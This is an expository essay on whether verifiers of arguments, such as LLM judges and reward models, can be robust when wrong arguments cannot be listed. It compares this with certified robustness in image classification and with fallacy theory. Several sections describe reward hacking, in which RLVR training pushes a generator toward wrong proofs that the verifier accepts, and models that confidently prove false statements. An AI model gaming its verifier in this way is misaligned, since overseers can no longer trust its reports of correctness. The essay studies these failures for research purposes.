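# Can a verifier of arguments be robust when the ways of being wrong cannot be listed?

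## What does a verifier of arguments do, and what is a threat model?

A verifier is a person, program or model that reads an answer and an argument for it, then accepts or rejects it. The prover is whoever or whatever submits the argument. Journal referees, examiners marking scripts, and language models that grade another model's proofs are all verifiers. Both terms come from the theory of computation, where the prover is powerful but untrusted and the verifier is trustworthy but can do only a limited amount of work. A prover may be honest, careless or deceptive, and the verifier usually has only the text to judge by.

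Here is a proof that 2 = 1. Let a and b be equal numbers, neither of them zero.

1. Since a = b, multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab.
2. Subtracting b² from both sides and factoring gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
3. Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b.
4. Since a = b, this reads 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1.

Line 3 is invalid because it divides by a − b, which is zero when a and b are equal, and division by zero is undefined. Dividing both sides of an equation by the same quantity is valid when that quantity is not zero, as in line 4, which divides by b. The letters make it easy to miss that line 3 divides by zero, so a reader who only checks whether each line resembles a familiar step will accept all four. Here the conclusion that 2 equals 1 is obviously false, which prompts readers to look for the error. A prover who wanted to get a wrong proof accepted would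 choose a claim whose truth the verifier did not already know.

### Completeness, soundness and accepted errors

A verifier takes a problem x and an argument z, including any final answer the argument reaches, and returns a verdict V(x, z), which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Many learned verifiers, whose behaviour comes from training, instead return a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as acceptance. The argument's actual correctness is written c(x, z), which is 1 if the argument is correct and 0 if it is not. The people who build a verifier control V but not c, and for a hard problem they may have no way to compute c.

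V and c can disagree in two ways. If c = 1 and V = 0, the verifier has turned away a correct argument and wasted an honest prover's work. If c = 0 and V = 1, a wrong argument has got through, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call this an accepted error. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

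Two properties together describe a good verifier:

- Completeness: for every problem x with a correct claim, an honest prover can supply an argument z such that c(x, z) = 1 and Pr[V(x, z) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every argument z with c(x, z) = 0, Pr[V(x, z) = 1] ≤ δ.

Here ε and δ are small numbers. The probability accounts for randomness in the verifier, since a language model may return different verdicts on the same text.

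Neither completeness nor soundness is useful alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. Establishing completeness takes one good argument per problem, while establishing soundness means covering every bad argument. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which trains a prover and a verifier as opponents in a game, uses definitions from complexity theory that reflect this difference. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound if no prover can trick it into a false "yes".

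A good score on a test set does not establish soundness, because soundness requires that no prover exists who can get the verifier to accept a wrong argument. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that if a machine-learning system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. That failure rate would be superb for a verifier that marks ordinary homework, but it means much less if the prover can search for a failing case, since the prover has to find it only once.

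### The conclusion and the reasoning

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, leaving 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Striking out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A verifier that compares the final answer with an answer key passes the pupil's work on 16/64, but a verifier that checks the argument should reject it.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared checking final answers with checking the reasoning behind them. They asked mathematics graduate students with competition experience to judge the reasoning in solutions to competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two openly available models whose training had rewarded right final answers. Of 146 problems that ask for an answer, the models got 117 (80.1%) right. The students found sound reasoning in only 39.7% of the 146, so about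 half of the right answers came from faulty reasoning. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 right, none with sound reasoning.

Newer models write far better proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark whole proofs. So the percentages from Guo and colleagues describe only the models of their time, but the distinction between the two checks still matters because it determines what c means. On a strict reading, c(x, z) = 1 only if the conclusion is right and every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. On a loose reading, a right final answer is enough, so the argument that cancels the 6s counts as correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*,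 use the loose reading for school word problems, where a program can compare each answer with the known one.

The loose reading is easy to apply but useless for proofs. When the task is to prove a stated theorem, the conclusion is given, so every submission ends with the right conclusion and only the reasoning is left to check. This report therefore uses c in the strict sense, except where a study scored only final answers.

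### Where learned verifiers work, and why training searches for their mistakes

The most familiar use of a verifier is grading, and a language model that grades is usually called a judge. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the MathArena team had a jury of language models grade the proofs, then reviewed every solution by hand because such judges have known biases, including a preference for their own output.

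Verifiers also choose among samples. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each problem and used a trained verifier to pick the one it scored highest. With enough training data, this considerably raised the share of problems solved. Results improved further with up to about 400 candidates, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier. If they are right, picking the highest score from a large enough pool was enough to select such solutions, even though the model had not been trained against the verifier and no solution was designed to fool it.

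For robustness, the most important use of a verifier is as a source of reward. A reward model scores outputs so that another model can learn to produce outputs that score higher. A process reward model scores each step of an argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to reproduce the scores mathematicians had given proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a generator to write proofs that this verifier would score highly.

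A verifier can also reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. During training, it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while citing flaws that were not there. Shao and colleagues added another model, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the cited flaws were real.

In reward training, the generator writes many arguments for each problem, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times, and no step uses c. Moya and colleagues make this precise for a verifier that never rejects a correct response. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The generator then produces a correct response with probability p(1 − q) and an accepted error with probability pq. Training maximises the sum of the two, p, regardless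 of how p divides between them.

Suppose that at the start of training the verifier accepts half of the model's responses (p = 0.5) and a tenth of the accepted responses are wrong (q = 0.1). The model is right 45% of the time. Later, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, so the reward has risen by more than half, but the model is right only 40% of the time. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. In the setting of Moya and colleagues, it happens exactly when, at some moment in training, p · dq/dt exceeds (1 − q) · dp/dt, meaning that the growing share of errors among accepted responses reduces correctness faster than rising acceptance increases it. Reward hacking can reinforce itself, because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share. But the condition can hold at one time and fail at another, and the share of errors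 can shrink if the updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour them over accepted errors.

A verifier can face persuasive wrong proofs even when nobody intends an attack, because models already write them without being asked to deceive. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked models to prove competition statements that had been altered to make them false. GPT-5, the best model at the time, accepted the false statement in 29% of cases. Training against a verifier strengthens the forms of any such tendency that pass the verifier.

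Wrongly accepted responses can't be detected from the training record either. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, responses and verdicts, and anything computed from it, has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. The theorem assumes that the record contains no information about c beyond the verdicts. A mathematician who read the responses would catch some errors, but she would be using outside knowledge of c. Their remedy is to obtain such knowledge through audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted responses are truly correct.

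A flaw in a verifier does harm in training only if the model comes to produce outputs that trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in RLVR, says that a systematic false positive is exploitable if the model in training can reach whatever triggers it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, concludes that the usual measures of a verifier, such as how often it agrees with human labels, overstate its worth as a source of reward, because they come from outputs that nobody had optimised against that verifier.

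### The three parts of a threat model

We can only ask whether a verifier withstands such a search once we have stated what the search may do. In computer security, that statement is called a threat model. In their work on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems, Carlini and colleagues say it should cover the adversary's capabilities, knowledge and goals. They require a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an adversary with no limits could flip bits in the network's weights, which would defeat any classifier. A threat model also defines what counts as a break. If researchers claim that a defence withstands one class of changes, a successful attack from outside that class may be informative, but it doesn't refute their claim.

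An adversary may know only the verifier's verdicts, every weight in its network, or something in between. Carlini and colleagues assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography. The defender may still keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as new random choices for each input. Assuming a knowledgeable adversary makes sense for verifiers in training. The generator of Shao and colleagues started from the verifier's own trained weights and was rewarded partly for predicting the verifier's score, so a defence could not have relied much on the generator's ignorance.

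Whoever writes the threat model must also decide what counts as success for the adversary. A malware filter's owner may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious. Soundness is one-sided in the same way, because the adversary wins if V(x, z) = 1 while c(x, z) = 0. It must still be decided whether a faulty proof of a true theorem is a win (on the strict reading of c it is), and whether the adversary needs only one accepted error or a certain rate of them.

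A threat model also specifies what the adversary can do. For image classifiers, the adversary usually starts from a real picture and may change each pixel by no more than a fixed small amount. A prover instead writes z from scratch, and z may be a sound proof with one sign changed, forty pages of correct algebra around one false lemma, or an appeal to a theorem that does not exist.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that work on attacks against language models almost always leaves the space of inputs unbounded, which makes attacks and defences hard to compare. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, define soundness only against provers from the same family of models as the honest one. In experiments they relax the definition further, to cover only a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to honest solutions.

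If the first part of the threat model allows "any text", claiming robustness means claiming full soundness, which has to hold even for wrong arguments that nobody has thought of yet. If it allows only a smaller set of texts, somebody has to describe that set, and nobody has a description of all the plausible ways to be wrong. What should we write in the first part, given that the adversary may submit any text?

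## Why can robustness in image classification be defined and certified?

Researchers who study image classifiers use distance to limit what an adversary may do. The adversary receives a real picture and may replace it with any picture close enough to it. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Two pictures of the same size are therefore two points in a space with many dimensions, and a program can calculate the distance between them.

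Let x be the original picture and ε the largest distance allowed. The perturbation set is a ball centred on x:

U(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

The shape of the ball depends on the measure of distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. A common choice is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, which lets the adversary move each pixel value up or down by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

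Once the set is fixed, the error rate has a robust counterpart. For a classifier h and a distribution D of labelled pictures (x, y), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, define the robust risk as

R(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ sup over x′ in U(x) of 1[h(x′) ≠ y] ]

The quantity inside the brackets is 1 if h mislabels at least one picture in the ball, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6 of 100 unaltered test pictures, and would mislabel another 19 if each were altered in some allowed way. Its robust risk on those 100 pictures is 25%. Robust risk can't be lower than the ordinary error rate, because every picture lies in its own ball. But it is an average over pictures, so it is weaker than soundness, which takes the worst case over problems as well as arguments.

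### What the ball provides

The formula compares h(x′) with y, the label of x, although nobody has labelled x′. This works because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so every point in a small ball has the same label as its centre. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. One human label therefore gives the right answer for every picture in the ball, including those that future attacks will produce. This fails if the ball is too large, because a big enough ball around a handwritten 3 also contains some 8s. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced this robustness metric meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

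Distance also makes it possible to prove robustness. A linear classifier computes w·x + b and picks a class by the sign of the result, and the distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the boundary is 4 units away. No perturbation of x shorter than 4 can change the class. This guarantee is called a certificate, and we can prove it without trying any attacks.

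Neural networks have no such simple formula. Some methods determine exactly whether any point in the ball would change the network's output, but as of 2019 they had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Conservative methods need less computation because they can leave an input uncertified even when no point in the ball would change the output.

### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. Their method wraps any base classifier f in a new classifier g:

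1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the picture x and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
3. Run f on each copy. The output of g is the class that f returns most often.
4. Let p_A be the probability that f returns this top class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at every point within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

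R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. If the noise level is 0.5, the top class has probability 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an adversary could then change a hundred values by about 0.116 each, or about 30 of the 255 steps, without changing the predicted class.

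The formula holds because the noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on x, which moves with the picture. If an adversary moves the picture by δ, and δ is short compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so f's verdicts on the two clouds can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier the move would affect most. With two classes, it is one whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and even then the top class keeps probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves the top class with at least 91% of the copies, and a move of 1 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 the guarantee falls to 50%, and g might switch to another class.

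The argument assumes nothing about f, so it works for a network of any size. R can't be increased without knowing more about f than p_A and p_B. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version gives a different answer.

In practice nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A, then set p_B to one minus that bound. If the bound was one half or less, the procedure abstained. It had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. The finite sample also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same class, the certified radius is just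 under 4σ.

A certificate guarantees only that g's answer stays the same throughout the ball, so the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test pictures that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. More noise (a larger σ) permits larger radii but hides more of the picture. In the ImageNet results of 2019, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

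Much of the later work tries to make f accurate on noisy pictures. *Diffusion* models, the networks behind many image generators, are good at removing noise. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the state of the art in smoothing is to place such a denoiser before the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser misjudges the noise and passes on pictures unlike those the classifier learned from. They searched for the noise that caused the most trouble, trained the classifier on the resulting pictures, and report the best certified ℓ2 accuracy to date on three standard benchmarks, including ImageNet.

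### Certified and empirical accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most robust classifiers have no certificate. Their builders use adversarial training, in which an attack searches the ball around each training picture for a change that fools the network, and the network trains on what the attack finds. The builders then attack the finished network and report how often it still answers correctly. Cohen and colleagues point out that when an attack on such a network fails, we learn only that this particular attack found nothing.

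An attack that misses harmful changes makes a classifier look more robust than it is. So for a given classifier and ball, measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. The upper limit has often been far too high. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three later papers showed to be less robust than first reported. They also describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger adversary. The stronger adversary could always copy the weaker one, so this result means the attack was badly run.

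RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The most robust of the 98 models classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. The 98 models averaged 53.44% under attack. On ImageNet, with half that radius, 30 models averaged 73.12% on unaltered pictures and 46.69% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10.

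*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 86.1% at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. Such a large improvement calls for some caution because the method calculates the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. A guarantee for the network itself also needs a bound on the approximation error.

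The 81.0% certified accuracy and the 75.28% accuracy under attack refer to different balls, so they don't show that the first has overtaken the second. The ℓ∞ ball allows an adversary to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, which amounts to an ℓ1 distance of about 96, far outside the ℓ1 ball of radius 3. But the ℓ1 ball allows an adversary to change a single value from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ ball forbids.

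Certificates also exist for text. The adversary is usually allowed to replace words with synonyms from a fixed list, for example "film" with "movie" in a review that a program classifies as favourable or unfavourable. If each word in a twenty-word review has four permitted substitutes, the perturbation set contains 5²⁰ texts, about 95 trillion, and a certificate covers them all without checking each one. Smoothing can be adapted to such sets because *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that requires neither continuous data nor Gaussian noise. But the original text's label applies to its variants only if the listed substitutions preserve the meaning that matters for the task. The certificate covers only rewordings of a given text, not new texts the adversary writes.

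### Does the ball match a real threat?

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether any real adversary would stay inside a small ball. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules, under which the adversary receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They then looked for a product or service where an attacker would need a changed picture that people could not tell from the original, and found no compelling case.

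Their examples suggest that attackers have easier options. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Somebody who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. Spammers compose images from scratch and only need the advertisement to get through, and a prover has the same freedom when it writes an argument.

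Norm balls also match human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes its appearance but usually moves it far in any of these distances. Gilmer and colleagues used this mismatch to attack the strongest defence then known for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered only the background of each image, by more than the defence's ball allowed, and the defence's accuracy fell to zero. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. Half the time, this caused an error within six attempts.

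Robustness inside the ball can make another attack easier. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the adversary submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This objection still applies. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures, while the best undefended model mislabels 0.5%. Part of the difference comes from network design, but defended models were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than undefended ones of the same or similar design.

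Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the norm-ball metric and co-wrote Gilmer's paper, disagreed with his colleagues on how to weigh these errors. He argued that whether an attacker can easily find and repeat errors matters more for security than how many there are. The right balance then depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

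### Adversaries outside the known set

The builder of a classifier may also have chosen too small a set. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) formalize this problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. The learner trains against a source set S(x), and the adversary draws on a target set T(x). The adversary is unforeseen if T(x) strictly contains S(x) for almost every x. For example, an adversary that makes changes of up to 8/255 is unforeseen if the learner trained with changes of up to 4/255. An adversary that rotates pictures counts as unforeseen only if it can also make every change in S(x).

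Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. L_T is at least as large as L_S, and Dai and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. Let φ(x) be the features that the network extracts from x before its final layers choose a class. Then

L_T − L_S ≤ k · V(φ, T), where V(φ, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ]

The constant k depends on how sharply the final layers and the loss function can respond to a change in the features. V measures how far the adversary can move those features. If the adversary can't move them far, training on the smaller set also protects the model on the larger one.

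The learner can't calculate V(φ, T) because it does not know T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how far V(φ, T) can exceed V(φ, S), which the learner can measure and reduce. In their experiments, adding a penalty on V to adversarial training improved robustness to several attacks not used in training. But the bound is useful only while T stays moderate, and they expect it to be large, possibly infinite, for unbounded changes. If T(x) contained every possible input, V would be the distance between the two most different feature vectors the network can produce. The loss would also stop being meaningful, since it applies the label of x to everything in T(x), and no single label is right for every input.

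Montasser and colleagues go further by replacing the description of the perturbation set with a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example (x, y), and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is correct on all of U(x) or returns a point in U(x) that the classifier gets wrong. The learner adds that point to its data with the label y, adjusts the classifier and queries the oracle again.

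This works for exactly those classes of classifier that are online learnable. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must predict each label before seeing the answer. A class is online learnable if some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence that a classifier in the class labels correctly. The Littlestone dimension of the class determines whether such a limit exists. Even some very simple classes are not online learnable, such as the classifiers that label a number positive if it lies above some cut-off. An adversary can keep choosing a number between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive, and declare each prediction wrong. Some cut-off always fits the answers so far, so there is no limit on the number of mistakes.

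When the Littlestone dimension is finite and some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, a simple algorithm needs a number of oracle calls that grows with the square of the dimension. Every algorithm needs a number of calls at least proportional to the dimension. These results hold for any perturbation set, but Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to build the set into the oracle, and that perfect attacks are generally intractable even for simple sets.

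They therefore also consider weaker forms of access. With an imperfect attacker that doesn't adapt, the learner can achieve a low error rate against future attacks from that same attacker. With a live attacker that may adapt, the learner can limit the total number of successful attacks if it receives each successful input and its correct label afterwards. (A different line of work gives guarantees for arbitrary test inputs by letting the classifier abstain.) For a verifier of arguments, the corresponding oracle would have to return a wrong argument that the verifier accepts, and it would need access to c to do this reliably.

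### Why language models did not get a ball

The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2026 conference version) compares this history with research on language models. It argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, even though the older problem of small perturbations remains largely unsolved.

They explain the difference in definition by pointing out that the right label for a picture depends on the picture. An adversary who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing, so researchers needed a rule that limited the adversary to changes that preserve the correct label, and they used a norm ball. Much of the work on language models concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Harmful text is unwanted whatever the input was, so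 there is no original input whose label must be preserved and no natural centre for a ball. A verifier falls between the two cases. Whether acceptance is an error depends on the argument, as with pictures, but the prover doesn't have to start from an argument whose correctness someone has already established.

The problem is harder to solve for text than for images, partly because text is discrete. An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input most increases the classifier's error. Words don't allow tiny changes, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. This makes it difficult to train against the strongest attacks, and there is no bounded set of inputs for a certificate to cover. Evaluation is also difficult because researchers commonly use a second language model to judge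 whether an output is harmful, and that model may itself be open to attack. If a defence filters outputs with a similar model, it can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs as the judge.

Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that the field has stopped studying toy problems and started on real ones. They accept that researchers could define toy problems for text, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than misclassification, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to define what the model must never output and to test whether it complies. A third is that newer models are harder to attack. They respond that robustness has improved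 in the average case but barely changed in the worst case.

For scientific work, they recommend narrow formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. Gilmer and colleagues give a reason to doubt that success on such problems would carry over. Defending against perturbations within a norm ball was one such problem, and the best solutions optimised the metric directly and gave little protection against other kinds of attack.

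## Is robustness to every wrong argument a well-defined property?

Robustness to every wrong argument is easy to write down. A verifier V has it if two conditions hold:

1. V(x, z) = 0 for every problem x and every text z with c(x, z) = 0.
2. V accepts at least a share 1 − ε of the correct arguments that honest provers submit.

The first condition is soundness with no limit on the text and no errors allowed, and the second is a form of completeness. If the verdicts are partly random, the first condition has to allow a small probability of error δ. The more attempts a prover gets, the smaller δ must be. Suppose δ is 1% and each submission gets a fresh random verdict. A prover who submits the same wrong proof 100 times may have a 63% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

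Unlike robust risk for images, this definition needs no perturbation set and no original argument for the adversary to alter. It is exact if c has a definite value for every problem and every text, even if nobody can test whether a particular verifier satisfies it.

### Why the number of texts is not the obstacle

The set of possible arguments and the set of pictures in a ball are both enormous. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of exactly 1,000 tokens, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an adversary may move each value up or down by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, each value has up to nine possible settings, and the ball can hold about 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰ pictures, far more than the number of 1,000-token texts.

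The size of the ball does no harm, because every picture in it inherits the label of the picture at its centre. Arguments don't inherit correctness from their neighbours. Take Euclid's proof that for every non-empty finite list of primes, some prime is not on the list:

1. Multiply the primes on the list together and call the product P. Let N = P + 1.
2. N is greater than 1, so some prime q divides N.
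3. If q were on the list, it would divide P as well as N, so it would divide the difference between them, which is 1. No prime divides 1.
4. So q is not on the list.

If we change the plus sign in line 1 to a minus sign, so that N = P − 1, line 3 still holds because P and N still differ by 1. But line 2 fails when the list contains only the number 2, because then P = 2 and N = 1, and no prime divides 1. For every other list, P is at least 3 and the argument works. Changing one character has made a correct proof wrong. If we then set N = 2P − 1 and replace P with 2P in line 3, the proof is correct again.

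The order of "every" and "some" in the claim matters just as much. "For every finite list of primes, some prime is not on it" is true, but "Some prime is not on any finite list of primes" is false, since each prime is on the list that contains only that prime. A careless reader could still find the same four lines equally convincing as an argument for either claim.

So no useful ball surrounds a correct proof, because a verifier that gave the same verdict to all texts within a few characters of each correct proof would accept Euclid's proof with the minus sign. Image classifiers should be stable under small changes, but a sound verifier of arguments must sometimes reverse its verdict when a single character changes. Some edits preserve correctness, such as renaming N as M throughout, but a certificate for them, like the synonym certificates for reviews, wouldn't cover a newly written argument.

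### Formal proofs, unsettled facts and informal arguments

There are no labels to inherit, so c must assign a value to each argument separately. How well it can do this depends on the kind of argument.

In a formal proof, each step applies a stated rule, and a program can check it (Lean is one language for such proofs). Someone who tried to formalise the version with the minus sign would have to prove that P − 1 is greater than 1 for every list, and would fail at the list that contains only 2. For formal proofs, c is a calculation that always finishes, so the definition of robustness is exact. A verifier that runs the checker satisfies it with ε = 0 if the checker has no bugs. A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses the problem somebody had in mind.

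Other claims are true or false even though no general procedure can determine which, as Alan Turing proved in 1936 for claims that a given computer program will never stop. If c records only whether such a claim is true, it has a definite value for every program, so it makes sense to ask whether a verifier ever accepts a false one. If it does, running the program until it stops will expose the error. But if the verifier has never made such an error, no amount of running programs will confirm that.

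Tests can refute a claim of robustness but can't establish it, as with claims that a bridge will stand for a century or that a large piece of software has no security holes. If an expert checks 1,000 randomly chosen arguments that the verifier accepted from one prover and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the arguments it accepts from that prover are wrong. Her result doesn't cover another prover, or the same prover after more training.

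Informal arguments raise a harder problem, because c itself is unsettled. Authors leave steps for readers to fill in, and readers disagree about how much can be left out. One examiner will fail Euclid's proof with the minus sign because line 2 is false as written. Another will only take off a mark for forgetting the special case where the list contains only 2, since anyone can see that 3 is missing from it. Such a proof could score 0.5 on the marking scale of Shao and colleagues, but c allows only 0 and 1, so somebody has to decide which it gets.

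It is therefore clearer to write c as c_s, where s is a standard for which gaps are acceptable. A verifier can be robust relative to a lenient standard but not a strict one. If s leaves some arguments undecided, the definition can require V to reject every clearly wrong argument and accept most clearly right ones, while allowing either verdict on the undecided ones. The definition requires less of V when s leaves more arguments undecided.

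Disagreement among graders also limits what anyone can measure. Suppose two experts each mark 100 proofs right or wrong and disagree about eight of them. Any verifier must contradict one expert on each of those eight, so its average disagreement with the two is at least 4%. No experiment with these graders could distinguish the verifier's real errors on those eight from differences between the experts' standards.

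Requiring only that each step be valid, meaning that its conclusion can't be false if its premises are true, is too weak to replace standards of proof in mathematics. García's *Are there valid instances of the fallacy of affirmation of the consequent?* discusses an example from the philosopher Gerald Massey: all bachelors are rich, all unmarried adult males are rich, so all unmarried adult males are bachelors. The premises don't support the conclusion, but the conclusion can't be false, so the argument is valid by the classical definition. García denies that it is valid, because otherwise any bad argument could be made valid by replacing its conclusion with a necessary truth. Theorems of mathematics are necessary truths too, so a "proof" that merely states the theorem would meet the classical definition. Validity also doesn't settle whether a step is small enough for the reader to see why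 it follows, which depends on the reader.

### Do wrong arguments have anything in common?

If wrong arguments had recognisable features of their own, a verifier could reject any argument that had them, without settling how complete a correct argument must be. Logicians have collected such features, called fallacies, since Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes fifteen core ones, including equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. One of its examples is the argument that death is happiness because both are the end of life, where "end" means finish for death and purpose for happiness. The definitions of the individual fallacies are often contested, according to the entry.

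Augustus De Morgan, a founder of modern logic, doubted in 1847 that anyone could classify the ways of falling into error. *Fallacies* (Read, 1914) defines a fallacy in purely negative terms, as "any failure to fulfil the conditions of proof". Under this definition, we have to know what a proof is to know what a fallacy is.

The modern debate began when C. L. Hamblin wrote in *Fallacies* (1970) that "we have no theory of fallacy". *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?* (Davies, 2012) gives Hamblin's two reasons for thinking that formal logic can't supply one. First, the rules of a logical system can only endorse certain arguments as acceptable within that system. Second, to apply the rules to an argument in ordinary language, someone must first match its words to the system's formulas, and the system has no rules for doing that.

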